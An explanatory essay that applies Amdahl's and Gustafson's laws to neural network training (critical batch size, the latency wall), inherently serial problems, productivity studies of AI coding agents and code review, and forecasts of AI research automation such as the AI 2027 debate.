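This works because the researcher wants a probability or an average rate. Forecasting next Tuesday's weather requires a simulation that starts from today's weather and runs through every step in between. Climate modellers can average over several simulations run in parallel, but the ocean changes slowly and each simulation needs a realistic ocean to start from. Klocke and colleagues had to produce their starting ocean with a separate simulation before the main runs could begin.

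## Training a neural network on many chips

Training a neural network, like simulating the weather, takes a long series of steps that have to run in order. The network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the network and measures the *loss*, which grows with the errors in the outputs. It then works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss (the *gradient*) and adjusts all the parameters slightly. The next step uses the adjusted parameters, so it can't start until this one finishes.

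Within a training step, the examples don't depend on one another, so each chip can process a share of the batch, and the chips then average their gradients. Extra chips can therefore shorten each step. Unlike in a weather model, they can also reduce the number of steps, because a larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, which allows a longer step.

### How large a batch is worth using

Each example gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. Averaging over a batch reduces the noise, and using four times as many examples halves the typical error. When the estimate is mostly noise, doubling the batch lets each step make almost twice as much progress. Once the estimate is nearly exact, doubling the batch doubles the computation but hardly improves the step.

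McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived an equation for this trade-off. It rearranges into two formulas for reaching a given loss with batches of B examples:

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

examples = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the smallest number of steps that any batch size could achieve, and E_min is the smallest number of examples. The *critical batch size*, B_crit, is E_min/S_min.

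| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of S_min | Examples, as a multiple of E_min |
|---|---|---|
| B_crit/4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| B_crit | 2 | 2 |
| 4 B_crit | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 B_crit | 1.06 | 17 |

Raising the batch size from B_crit to 4 B_crit takes four times as many chips if each chip processes the same number of examples per step. The run then finishes in 62.5% of the time and uses 2.5 times as many chip-hours.

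S_min corresponds to the serial term in Amdahl's formula. Suppose each chip handles b examples per step and every step takes the same time. N chips then use a batch of N × b, and training takes S_min + (E_min/b)/N steps. Adding chips reduces only the second term, which is inversely proportional to N. On one chip, the serial fraction is b/(b + B_crit). If b is 1,000 and B_crit is 99,000, that fraction is 1%, and no number of chips can train the network more than 100 times as fast as one chip.

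In Amdahl's model, the surplus processors are idle during the serial work, whereas in training every chip is busy at every step, even when the batch is so large that most of its examples contribute almost nothing to training. Full utilisation is therefore poor evidence that a training run is efficient. Lu describes a similar case in graphics, where filling in the pixels of an image is highly parallel, but more computing barely improves the picture once the resolution and the visible surfaces are settled.

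McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation makes "many unfounded assumptions", so the case for the formulas depends on their experiments. They trained networks at a wide range of batch sizes, tuning the size of the adjustments separately for each, and the trade-off curves fitted well in most cases. B_crit ran from 20 images for a small image-compressing network to at least 10 million observations for the team version of the video game Dota 2. (That last figure is the batch the Dota team was using, because a full comparison would have cost too much.)

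They also proposed a shortcut that estimates B_crit from gradient noise during a single run, but it was accurate only to within about a factor of ten. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* notes that the method was used in training GPT-3, and questions whether it is reliable, given its strong assumptions.

B_crit typically rose tenfold or more during a run, so a program can start with small batches and enlarge them later. B_crit also depends on the training method. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) found much larger critical batches with Adam and K-FAC, two methods that rescale the gradient before using it, than with the plain method. The amount of serial work depends partly on the method, as it did with program loading at Sandia.

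### Does the useful batch grow with the job?

Gustafson's formula would apply if larger training jobs could use proportionally larger batches, because the number of steps would then stay the same. McCandlish and colleagues expected B_crit to grow somewhat with larger jobs. They found that it rises as the loss falls, and larger networks reach a lower loss. At equal loss, however, the size of the network made little difference to B_crit.

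Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the effects of model size and data size on the critical batch size. They trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text and counted the steps needed to reach a target loss at each batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which a run needs 20% more steps than it would if doubling the batch size always halved the steps.

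More training data makes larger batches useful, while a larger model alone has little effect. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the critical batch grew as the 0.47 power of model size. On the fitted curve, it rises from about 1,000 passages at 151 million parameters to 2,600 at 1.2 billion. (Each passage has 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) When the amount of text stayed at 3 billion tokens, the same eightfold increase in model size raised the critical batch only from about 960 passages to 1,150. When the model stayed at 302 million parameters and the amount of text varied, the critical batch grew about as much as it had when both grew together.

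Their theory partly supports this. They prove that for a simple linear model, the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data under some conditions but stays at one example under others.

Published figures disagree partly because they measure different things. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as the one that doubles the number of examples needed, while Zhang and colleagues define it as the one that adds 20%. Converting between the two definitions changes the smaller model's figure from 1,000 passages to about 3,400. The *optimal* batch size is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes it from the critical batch size and remarks that the cost of experiments has severely limited research on it.

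The growth rates differ too. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, had no direct measurement, so they inferred a rate from the link between loss and B_crit. Their baseline batch grows as the one-sixth power of total computing. They contrast it with a 2024 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported a power of 0.33. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 times as much computing, for a model 100 times as large and 100 times as much text:

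| Rule | Growth of the batch | Growth of the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, baseline | 4.6 times | 22 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8.7 times | 11 times |
| DeepSeek | 21 times | 4.8 times |

The DeepSeek rule is the least reliable guide here. Zhang and colleagues point out that it describes the optimal batch size, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph add that many of the models it was based on had trained on more text than was efficient for their size.

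Zhang and colleagues' rule comes from small models, but *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used it to choose batch sizes for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, about six times the most text used in the original experiments. To be safe, the paper kept batch sizes at least 20% below the predicted limit.

Under all three rules, both the batch and the number of steps grow. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, which run one after another within each step. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline, doubling both the model's size and the amount of training text quadruples the computation and makes the critical path about 1.9 times as long. This is very close to Karbowski's example, in which serial work doubles while parallel work quadruples, so a limit on waiting time still limits the size of the job.

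### The largest run that fits in three months

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the same research, estimates this cap. (Epoch AI, where Erdil worked, is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.) The summary assumes that every matrix multiplication, however small, takes at least 9 microseconds, because starting it and exchanging results between chips both take time.

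A typical layer needs two multiplications in sequence on the way forward, to produce the outputs, and two on the way back, to produce the gradient. With 120 layers, a step takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. Three months have room for about 1.8 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens a step, the network sees some 7 quadrillion tokens. A common rule for using computing efficiently calls for 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model has nearly 400 trillion parameters. In general,

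parameters ≤ (training time × batch size) / (80 × layers × delay)

Training that model takes about 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations, which Epoch AI calls the "latency wall". The largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵.

Efficiency falls long before the wall. As a developer spreads the work over more chips, each chip multiplies smaller pieces of the matrices, and its arithmetic shrinks faster than the data it must move. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the limit of efficient training at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, beyond which each chip runs at less than 80% of the rate it could sustain alone. Past this limit, extra chips still shorten the run, but at a rising cost, until they stop shortening it at the wall.

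Epoch AI expected training runs to reach the efficient limit about three years after late 2024. Its own figures suggest closer to four years, since the limit was 400 times the size of the largest run and the amount of computing used for training was growing four- to fivefold a year.

The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions because the computing needed rises with the square of the number of parameters. Doubling the batch, halving the delay, or halving the number of layers would each quadruple the largest possible run, and allowing nine months instead of three would multiply it by nine. The three-month limit is a commercial judgment. Epoch AI argues that runs rarely last more than six months because the hardware and methods go out of date, but on a separate page about training times it puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months.

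The efficient limit depends most on the batch rule. In the Epoch AI article, switching to Zhang and colleagues' rule raises the limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰. With DeepSeek's rule, the limit is 3 × 10³³, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. The limit therefore varies by a factor of more than 100,000 depending on an exponent that researchers have measured only on small models. Zhang and colleagues' largest model had 1.2 billion parameters, while a run at even the lowest of these limits would train one with about 15 trillion.

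Making networks wider instead of deeper would also help. Zhang and colleagues found that quadrupling a model's size had the same effect on the useful batch size whether they added width or layers, so a wider, shallower model could still use batches as large. Nobody seems to know how much performance a shallower network would lose. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had to infer the usual growth in depth from models that other researchers had built for a different purpose.

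Money or electricity may limit training runs before the latency wall does. At rental prices in September 2024, a run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* lists the latency wall as one of four possible obstacles. According to The Decoder, that study found that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030 and that power and chip production were the biggest constraints.

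### Problems that resist parallel computation

A trained network may also have to solve problems that have a long critical path. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many important problems are like this, and that adding parallel computing alone will not solve them.

They call a problem *parallel* if, for each n, a circuit can solve every case of size n, with the number of components growing no faster than some power of n and the longest path through the circuit growing no faster than some power of log n. They call any other problem *inherently serial*.

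Extra processors can still speed up an inherently serial problem. In Rule 110, for example, each cell in a row is on or off, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Computing 1,000 new rows of 1,000 cells takes a million updates, which 1,000 processors can do in 1,000 rounds, one row per round. If Rule 110 is inherently serial, no feasible number of processors can cut n rounds to a power of log n in every case.

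Earlier researchers had shown that one pass through a transformer, the usual design for language models, can solve only problems that a constant-depth circuit can solve, given fixed numerical precision and a fixed number of layers. Liu and colleagues prove that diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in many stages, have the same limit if the network inside them does, and that adding stages doesn't remove it. They also prove that choosing well in some sequential decision problems requires serial computation.

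But nobody has proved that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial. Most theorists believe such problems exist, and the paper assumes they do. Rule 110 can simulate any computer, so if they exist, predicting its cells is one of them.

The paper then hypothesises that four entire classes of problem are inherently serial: simulating cellular automata such as Rule 110, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequential decisions and answering mathematical questions. At one point it calls current models "provably incapable" of solving these in general, which is more than it proves. The case is weakest for mathematical questions, which have no single rule to analyse. The hypothesis in the title, that progress on such problems requires more serial computation, is a prediction about machine learning rather than a theorem.

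Language models can perform more serial steps than a single pass allows by writing out intermediate results. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so a longer answer adds serial steps. These steps take time, so Liu and colleagues recommend developing faster processors as well as more parallel ones.

The argument concerns the hardest cases and exact answers. The proof that moving bodies can imitate a computer uses billiard balls in a special arrangement, and most real systems may allow shortcuts. An approximate answer may also be enough, as with Folding@home's estimates of folding rates.

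## Writing software with AI agents

A software team that uses AI agents can produce code much faster, but somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and deliver it to users. This is like the club's mailing with a faster way to fill envelopes. The main difference is that more code usually needs more checking, whereas the club needed only one letter however many invitations it sent.

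### One stage eight times faster

Suppose a team spends 40 hours on each new version of its program: 8 on planning, 16 on coding, 8 on code review and 8 on release. If agents cut the coding to 2 hours, each version takes 26 hours, a speedup of 1.5. Coding was 40% of the work, so even instant coding would give a speedup of only 1.7.

The team could instead put more into each version. Suppose it writes eight times as much code, while planning and release still take 8 hours each:

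| Version | By hand | With agents | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 40 hours | 26 hours | 1.5 |
| 8 times the code, 8 times the review | 208 hours | 96 hours | 2.2 |
| 8 times the code, same review | 152 hours | 40 hours | 3.8 |

The last row follows Gustafson's assumption that only the accelerated part of the job grows. In the middle row, review grows with the code and takes up 64 of the 96 hours. When review grows this way, the speedup stays below 2.4 however large the version is, because each batch of code that took 24 hours to write and review by hand still takes 10 hours with agents.

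These figures also assume that people who used to write code can use the time they save to review it. If they keep coding and the reviewers work the same hours, the team writes eight batches of code for every one it reviews and finishes no more software than it used to. At one reviewed batch a week, the backlog after ten weeks would take another 70 weeks to clear.

More reviewers could share the work of review, so it isn't strictly serial. It limits the speedup here because the team has added agents but not reviewers. The team can ease the limit by moving people to review, letting agents do some of the reviewing, or checking less.

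### Anthropic's figures

The factor of eight comes from *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Merging code means adding it to the shared version of a program.) Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

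Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In its March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers in other research have overestimated how much AI helped them.

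The two figures are hard to reconcile if AI speeds up only the coding. With coding eight times as fast and everything else unchanged, output could rise fourfold only if coding had previously taken up 86% of working time. This is a rough check because the figures describe different groups of staff, but it suggests that agents also shorten other stages, that the estimates are too high, or both. Agents do some of the other work. In one incident, Claude took about two hours to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

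An Anthropic essay reports that human review has become a new bottleneck, and cites Amdahl's law. Claude now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. In a test on older code, Anthropic found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The essay doesn't estimate how much output the company loses to slow review. Anthropic is also describing its own product, so the outside studies matter more.

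### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can inspect before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

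Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so he and his co-authors compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. In their preferred estimate, AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and kept rising as the developer used them more.

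The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically conclusive. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. In code collections that the company had started before 2022, the gain was only 12% and could have been due to chance.

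Developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by changing how it reviewed code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
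|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume shows that the number of pull requests with written human comments grew by a factor of about 1.7, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and most of the additional pull requests were approved without comment. This company falls somewhere between the last two rows of the table in the four-stage example, because it tripled the volume of code but not the amount of careful human review.

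It is unclear whether the company lost anything by this. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues. But these measures miss many defects and the cost of maintaining code that few people have read. Human review also remained slow where it still took place. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

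### From lines of code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect of AI beyond merged changes, through the later stages of producing finished software. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Comparing adopters with apparent non-users from the same period could have been misleading, because some of those developers may have been using AI privately.

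The table shows the increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents write and edit whole files while the developer watches. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes, and a *release* is a numbered version of a program for others to use.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
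| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The paper's headline figures also include unsupervised agents. Together, the three kinds of tool raise commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. These totals add up effects from different groups of developers, since the autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The figure for releases is also less reliable than the others, because Claude Code users made 29% more releases, but the increase was about 1% or less for the two other supervised tools with separate results.

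Developers may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. The paper tested this with two tools that contain no AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but adopting Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%. Docker itself may have caused some of that rise, but even if all of it were due to timing, most of the 109% rise would remain. An error of that size would matter much more for the 20% rise in releases.

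To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as combining the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by A and the human effort stays the same, this stage's output rises by a factor of

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage's output responds to the previous stage's output. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. At σ = 0, extra code is useless without extra effort. At σ = 1/2, the expression becomes 1/((1 − θ) + θ/A), which is Amdahl's formula for speeding up one part of a job.

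Values of about 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ best fit the autocomplete results. With these values, an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only 59%, whereas Amdahl's formula with the same θ would allow it to quadruple. After all five later stages, unlimited code would raise releases by about 9%. Supervised agents raised releases by more than that, presumably because they also help with commits and pull requests.

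The model is stricter than Amdahl's formula because it assumes that human effort at each stage is fixed, like that of the coders in the example, who kept coding while the review queue grew. The paper calls this assumption a significant simplification, since developers can move their time to the stages that need it. In an interview with Eastwood for *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommended that firms shift effort in this way. They could make coding teams smaller and move the resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

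The last stage is finding users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New releases also recovered or rose in Google's store and the Chrome extension store, but not on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. Total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in the iPhone, Google or Chrome stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

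The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time than before to discover and try them. If time is the problem, users' attention is another limit that faster coding doesn't remove. Demirer and colleagues also conclude that the extra apps brought no noticeable benefit from suiting individual users better. That seems too strong, because an app written for a family or a small office could be very useful and never get ten ratings. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is where Anthropic reports its gains.

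### Work that nobody would otherwise have done

If Gustafson is right about how people use extra resources, many of the gains will come from doing more work rather than finishing the same work faster. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and do clean-up jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this.

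The gain from this work depends on how much the company values having fewer errors, which may be less than the cost of the four years of labour the fixes would have taken by hand. Suppose an engineer costs $250,000 a year, so that the fixes would have cost $1 million by hand, and that Claude and the supervising engineer cost $50,000. Nobody had been willing to spend $1 million on the fixes, presumably because the company did not think they were worth that much. If fewer errors are worth $200,000 to it, the gain is $150,000. Valuing the fixes at $1 million would put the gain at $950,000, more than six times as much.

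The company probably valued the fixes at between $50,000 and $1 million, since it bought them at the lower price but not at the higher one. They could have been worth more than $1 million if the company had misjudged the problem or could not find anyone able to do the work. That is possible, since Anthropic says people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind.

The same problem affects estimates of speedup. Suppose a team spends 100 hours a week on planned work, and agents cut that to 50. The team spends the other 50 hours on clean-up that would have taken 350 hours by hand. In 100 hours, it now does work that would have taken 450 hours by hand, a speedup of 4.5.

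The benefit is probably smaller. The team never chose to spend 350 hours on clean-up by hand, so the clean-up is worth less to it than 350 hours of planned work. But the team chose the clean-up over another 100 hours' worth of planned work that it could have done in the same time. If there was enough equally useful planned work to choose from, the team's output is worth between 2 and 4.5 times as much as before.

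The four years of human labour never took place, and neither did the one-processor run of the enlarged Sandia jobs. The Sandia team could estimate its missing run from detailed timings, but the four years are one engineer's guess. Anthropic's poll avoids part of this problem because it covered projects that people would have worked on anyway. The count of merged code includes work that people would not otherwise have done, which may be one reason it rose by more than the estimates of output.

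### The novelty bottleneck

*The Novelty Bottleneck* treats human effort as the part of AI-assisted work that limits the speedup. It divides a task into E small decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably guess what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. People also have to check the agent's output, correct its errors and divide the task into suitable pieces. If each of these costs a constant amount per decision, the total human effort is

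H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c's are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing. Twice the task therefore takes twice the human effort. A better agent reduces the cost per decision, but the effort still grows in proportion to the task.

The paper's simulations illustrate this for tasks in which 30% of the decisions are novel. With an ordinary agent, the average decision takes a person 84% as much effort as specifying a novel one. This falls to 36% with an agent that makes fewer mistakes and corrects most of them itself. It cannot fall below 30% unless the agent also learns to guess what the person wants.

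In this model, ν replaces the serial fraction in Amdahl's formula. Because ν stays constant, human work grows in proportion to the task, so the maximum speedup is the same for large and small tasks. Doing more routine work in the same time, which is the paper's interpretation of Gustafson's law, also requires checking that takes little human effort, because human effort still grows with the amount of work if somebody has to inspect it all.

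Novel decisions are only loosely comparable to serial work, because several people can divide them up. By the paper's calculation, a team's completion time could grow only as the square root of the task's size, although total effort would still grow in proportion to the size.

The straight-line growth is also an assumption, as the paper acknowledges. It could fail if the agent learns during the task. If the chance that the agent needs to ask is 1 at the first decision, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on, a person would have to answer about 7 questions in a task of 1,000 decisions and 14 in a task of a million. Current agents can keep notes and earlier instructions in view, but according to the paper this is much weaker than real learning. The assumption could also fail if one general instruction settles many later decisions, as when a team adopts a rule for how every program should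 report errors.

### Does judgement stay human?

The most doubtful assumption is that people will continue to do the checking. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests with written human comments grew about half as fast as the total number of pull requests, because AI reviewers took over part of the work. This is consistent with the model, which allows better agents to reduce the effort of checking, and it shows that this effort can fall quickly. The evidence would be stronger if the study showed whether the AI reviews were as good as the human ones they replaced or whether the company accepted more risk.

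Specifying what to do may be harder to hand over to agents. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the results. In those tasks, an engineer had chosen the problem and Claude had to work out how to solve it. In a separate test of research decisions, the newest model often suggested a better next step when a researcher had made a poor choice, but did so only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well. So the fraction of decisions that need a person appears to be shrinking, but the evidence does not show that it is close to zero.

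If agents cut review in the original four-stage example from 8 hours to 1, each version would take 19 hours, 16 of them for planning and release. The speedup would be 2.1. Similarly, Anthropic reports that its staff, working with Claude, now produce far more ideas, tools and new projects than the company can pursue.

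## Automating the stages of AI research

AI researchers write a lot of software, so slow code review can delay them as it does other programmers. They also have to wait for experiments, which usually involve training a network. A typical project has five stages: choosing a question, coding an experiment, running it, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next. *Research automation* is the use of AI systems to do some or all of this work. People who doubt that it will bring very large gains argue that the slowest stage limits how much research can speed up.

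Suppose a project takes 100 hours by hand, and AI does some of the stages 50 times as fast:

| Stage | By hand | AI codes and interprets | AI does everything except run the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Coding | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Running experiments | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Interpreting | 30 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Deciding what to do next | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Total hours | 100 | 21.6 | 11.8 |
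| Speedup | 1 | 4.6 | 8.5 |

Coding and interpreting took 80% of the time before automation, but doing them 50 times as fast gives an overall speedup of less than five. Doing them instantly would give exactly five. Choosing and deciding together took only 10 hours, but automating them as well nearly doubles the overall speedup.

The experiments then take up 85% of the remaining time. Better AI researchers wouldn't make the chips run faster, but they might need fewer experiments to get the same result. Much of the disagreement about research automation is over how many fewer experiments they would need.

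### The dispute over AI 2027

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues released *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI speeds up AI research until it produces *superintelligence*, an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. They estimated how long people would need for each step without AI tools or additional chips, and then how much AI would shorten it. Steve Newman summarised their median estimates in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*:

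| Milestone | Speedup of AI research once AI reaches it | Time people alone would need to reach the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3.4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | |

If each speedup lasted until the next milestone, these 117 years of work would take less than two.

Newman objected that such speedups leave almost no room for work that AI can't accelerate. By Amdahl's formula, a speedup of 250 is impossible if AI fails to speed up even 0.4% of the work, and a speedup of 2,000 is impossible if it fails to speed up even 0.05%. Developing an AI model also involves collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking for safety problems, and some of these will be harder to automate than others. In the discussion below the post, Newman imagined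 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives little help with ten of them, research can go at most about 100 times as fast, however good AI is at the other 190.

The forecasters had anticipated this objection. Suppose coding and running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to speed it up. Amdahl's formula would cap the speedup at 2. But if AI chooses experiments that each yield three times as much progress, researchers need only a third as many. Coding and running them then takes a sixth of the original total time, and the cap rises to 6. Amdahl's formula still holds for any given set of experiments, but choosing better experiments makes the set smaller.

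Newman thought this oversimplified research, because progress isn't the product of just two factors, and good choices can't compensate for every other weakness. He also expected AI to learn to code experiments long before it learned to choose them well.

Newman changed his mind after a different reply, from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who did not co-write *AI 2027*. Greenblatt pointed out that the milestones already refer to the weakest relevant skill, so a superhuman AI researcher has to outdo human researchers at whatever task would otherwise hold up the work. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. He added that such broad definitions might make the milestones take longer to reach, because a superhuman AI researcher would be close to superhuman at everything,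 and people would have to build it without its help.

So the disagreement moved from how much AI would speed up research to when it would be good enough to do so. Lifland expected AI to gain the necessary skills at about the same time. He argued that a coding task that takes a person months is often vague and hard to check partway through, so an AI that can do it will probably be good at other vague work too. Newman remained unsure, partly because he knew of no full list of the activities that go into building a new model.

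Another commenter argued that an AI researcher doesn't have to be better than people at every activity, because it would also be faster. If it only matched them at Newman's ten stubborn activities but ran 30 times as fast, the cap of 100 would become 3,000. Newman answered that even many fast researchers might not be worth much if they chose poor experiments. Such AI wouldn't meet the milestones, by definition, but laboratories may have to work with it for years before they reach them.

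However skilled an AI is, a given experiment takes just as long to run. One commenter guessed that much better *research taste*, or judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, could make a fixed amount of computing over 100 times as useful if the AI also made no mistakes in carrying them out. He reasoned that the best employee of an AI company is perhaps ten times better at using computing than a typical one, so an AI two such tenfold gaps ahead of the best employee would be 100 times better than that employee. Both the tenfold figure and the assumption that the gains continue beyond human ability are guesses.

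### Five researchers on 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) put a similar scenario to five current or former employees of leading AI companies. In the scenario, the company gets 30 digital copies of every employee, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a human, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. Computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the company has enough extra chips to run the copies.

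The researchers thought AI progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed how uncertain they were. Under Amdahl's formula, these speedups imply that about 5% to 50% of present research time would not shrink. For comparison, *AI 2027* forecast a 25-fold speedup from AI systems better than the best human researcher.

Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so having more people to think of experiments would not help enormously. They disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One thought many people are already good at choosing them and that noisy results limit how good anyone can become. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case an AI that found more of them could gain a great deal.

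Automating coding would speed up small experiments more than large ones, because coding takes up most of the time they require. Researchers also find most bugs in small trial runs, so flawless code would save little time on large experiments. But small experiments can't always replace large ones. One researcher gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might have tried this method and dropped it.

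Some work needs little computing power. For example, abundant labour could produce many more specialised versions of existing models, or better instructions and tools for using them.

The sample is only five people, whom Forethought found through its own professional contacts. Forethought thinks they represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much research work, so the answers are forecasts.

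### How far labour can replace computing

Demirer and colleagues used the elasticity of substitution, σ, for code and human effort. It can also describe how easily research labour makes up for a shortage of computing. If laboratories respond to chips becoming 10% cheaper relative to researchers by using about 20% more chips per researcher, σ is about 2. If they use the same number of chips per researcher whatever the price, σ is 0.

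The formula for research effort has the same form as theirs, with research computing, K, and research labour, L, as its inputs:

effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on computing. Set K and L to 1 at the start, then let labour grow while computing stays the same. If σ is less than 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. The formula is then left with only its first term, and effort can never exceed γ^(1/ρ). If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The table shows the effect of 900 times as much labour when γ is one half:

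| σ | Research effort with 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's formula) | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 1 | 30 | None |
| 2.58 | About 300 | None |

At σ = 0, research goes only as fast as its scarcest input allows, and extra labour does not speed it up. Amdahl's formula is less strict, because saving time on one stage always shortens the whole project. The answers in the Forethought interviews, which range from 2 to 20, correspond to values of σ between 0.5 and a little over 0.9.

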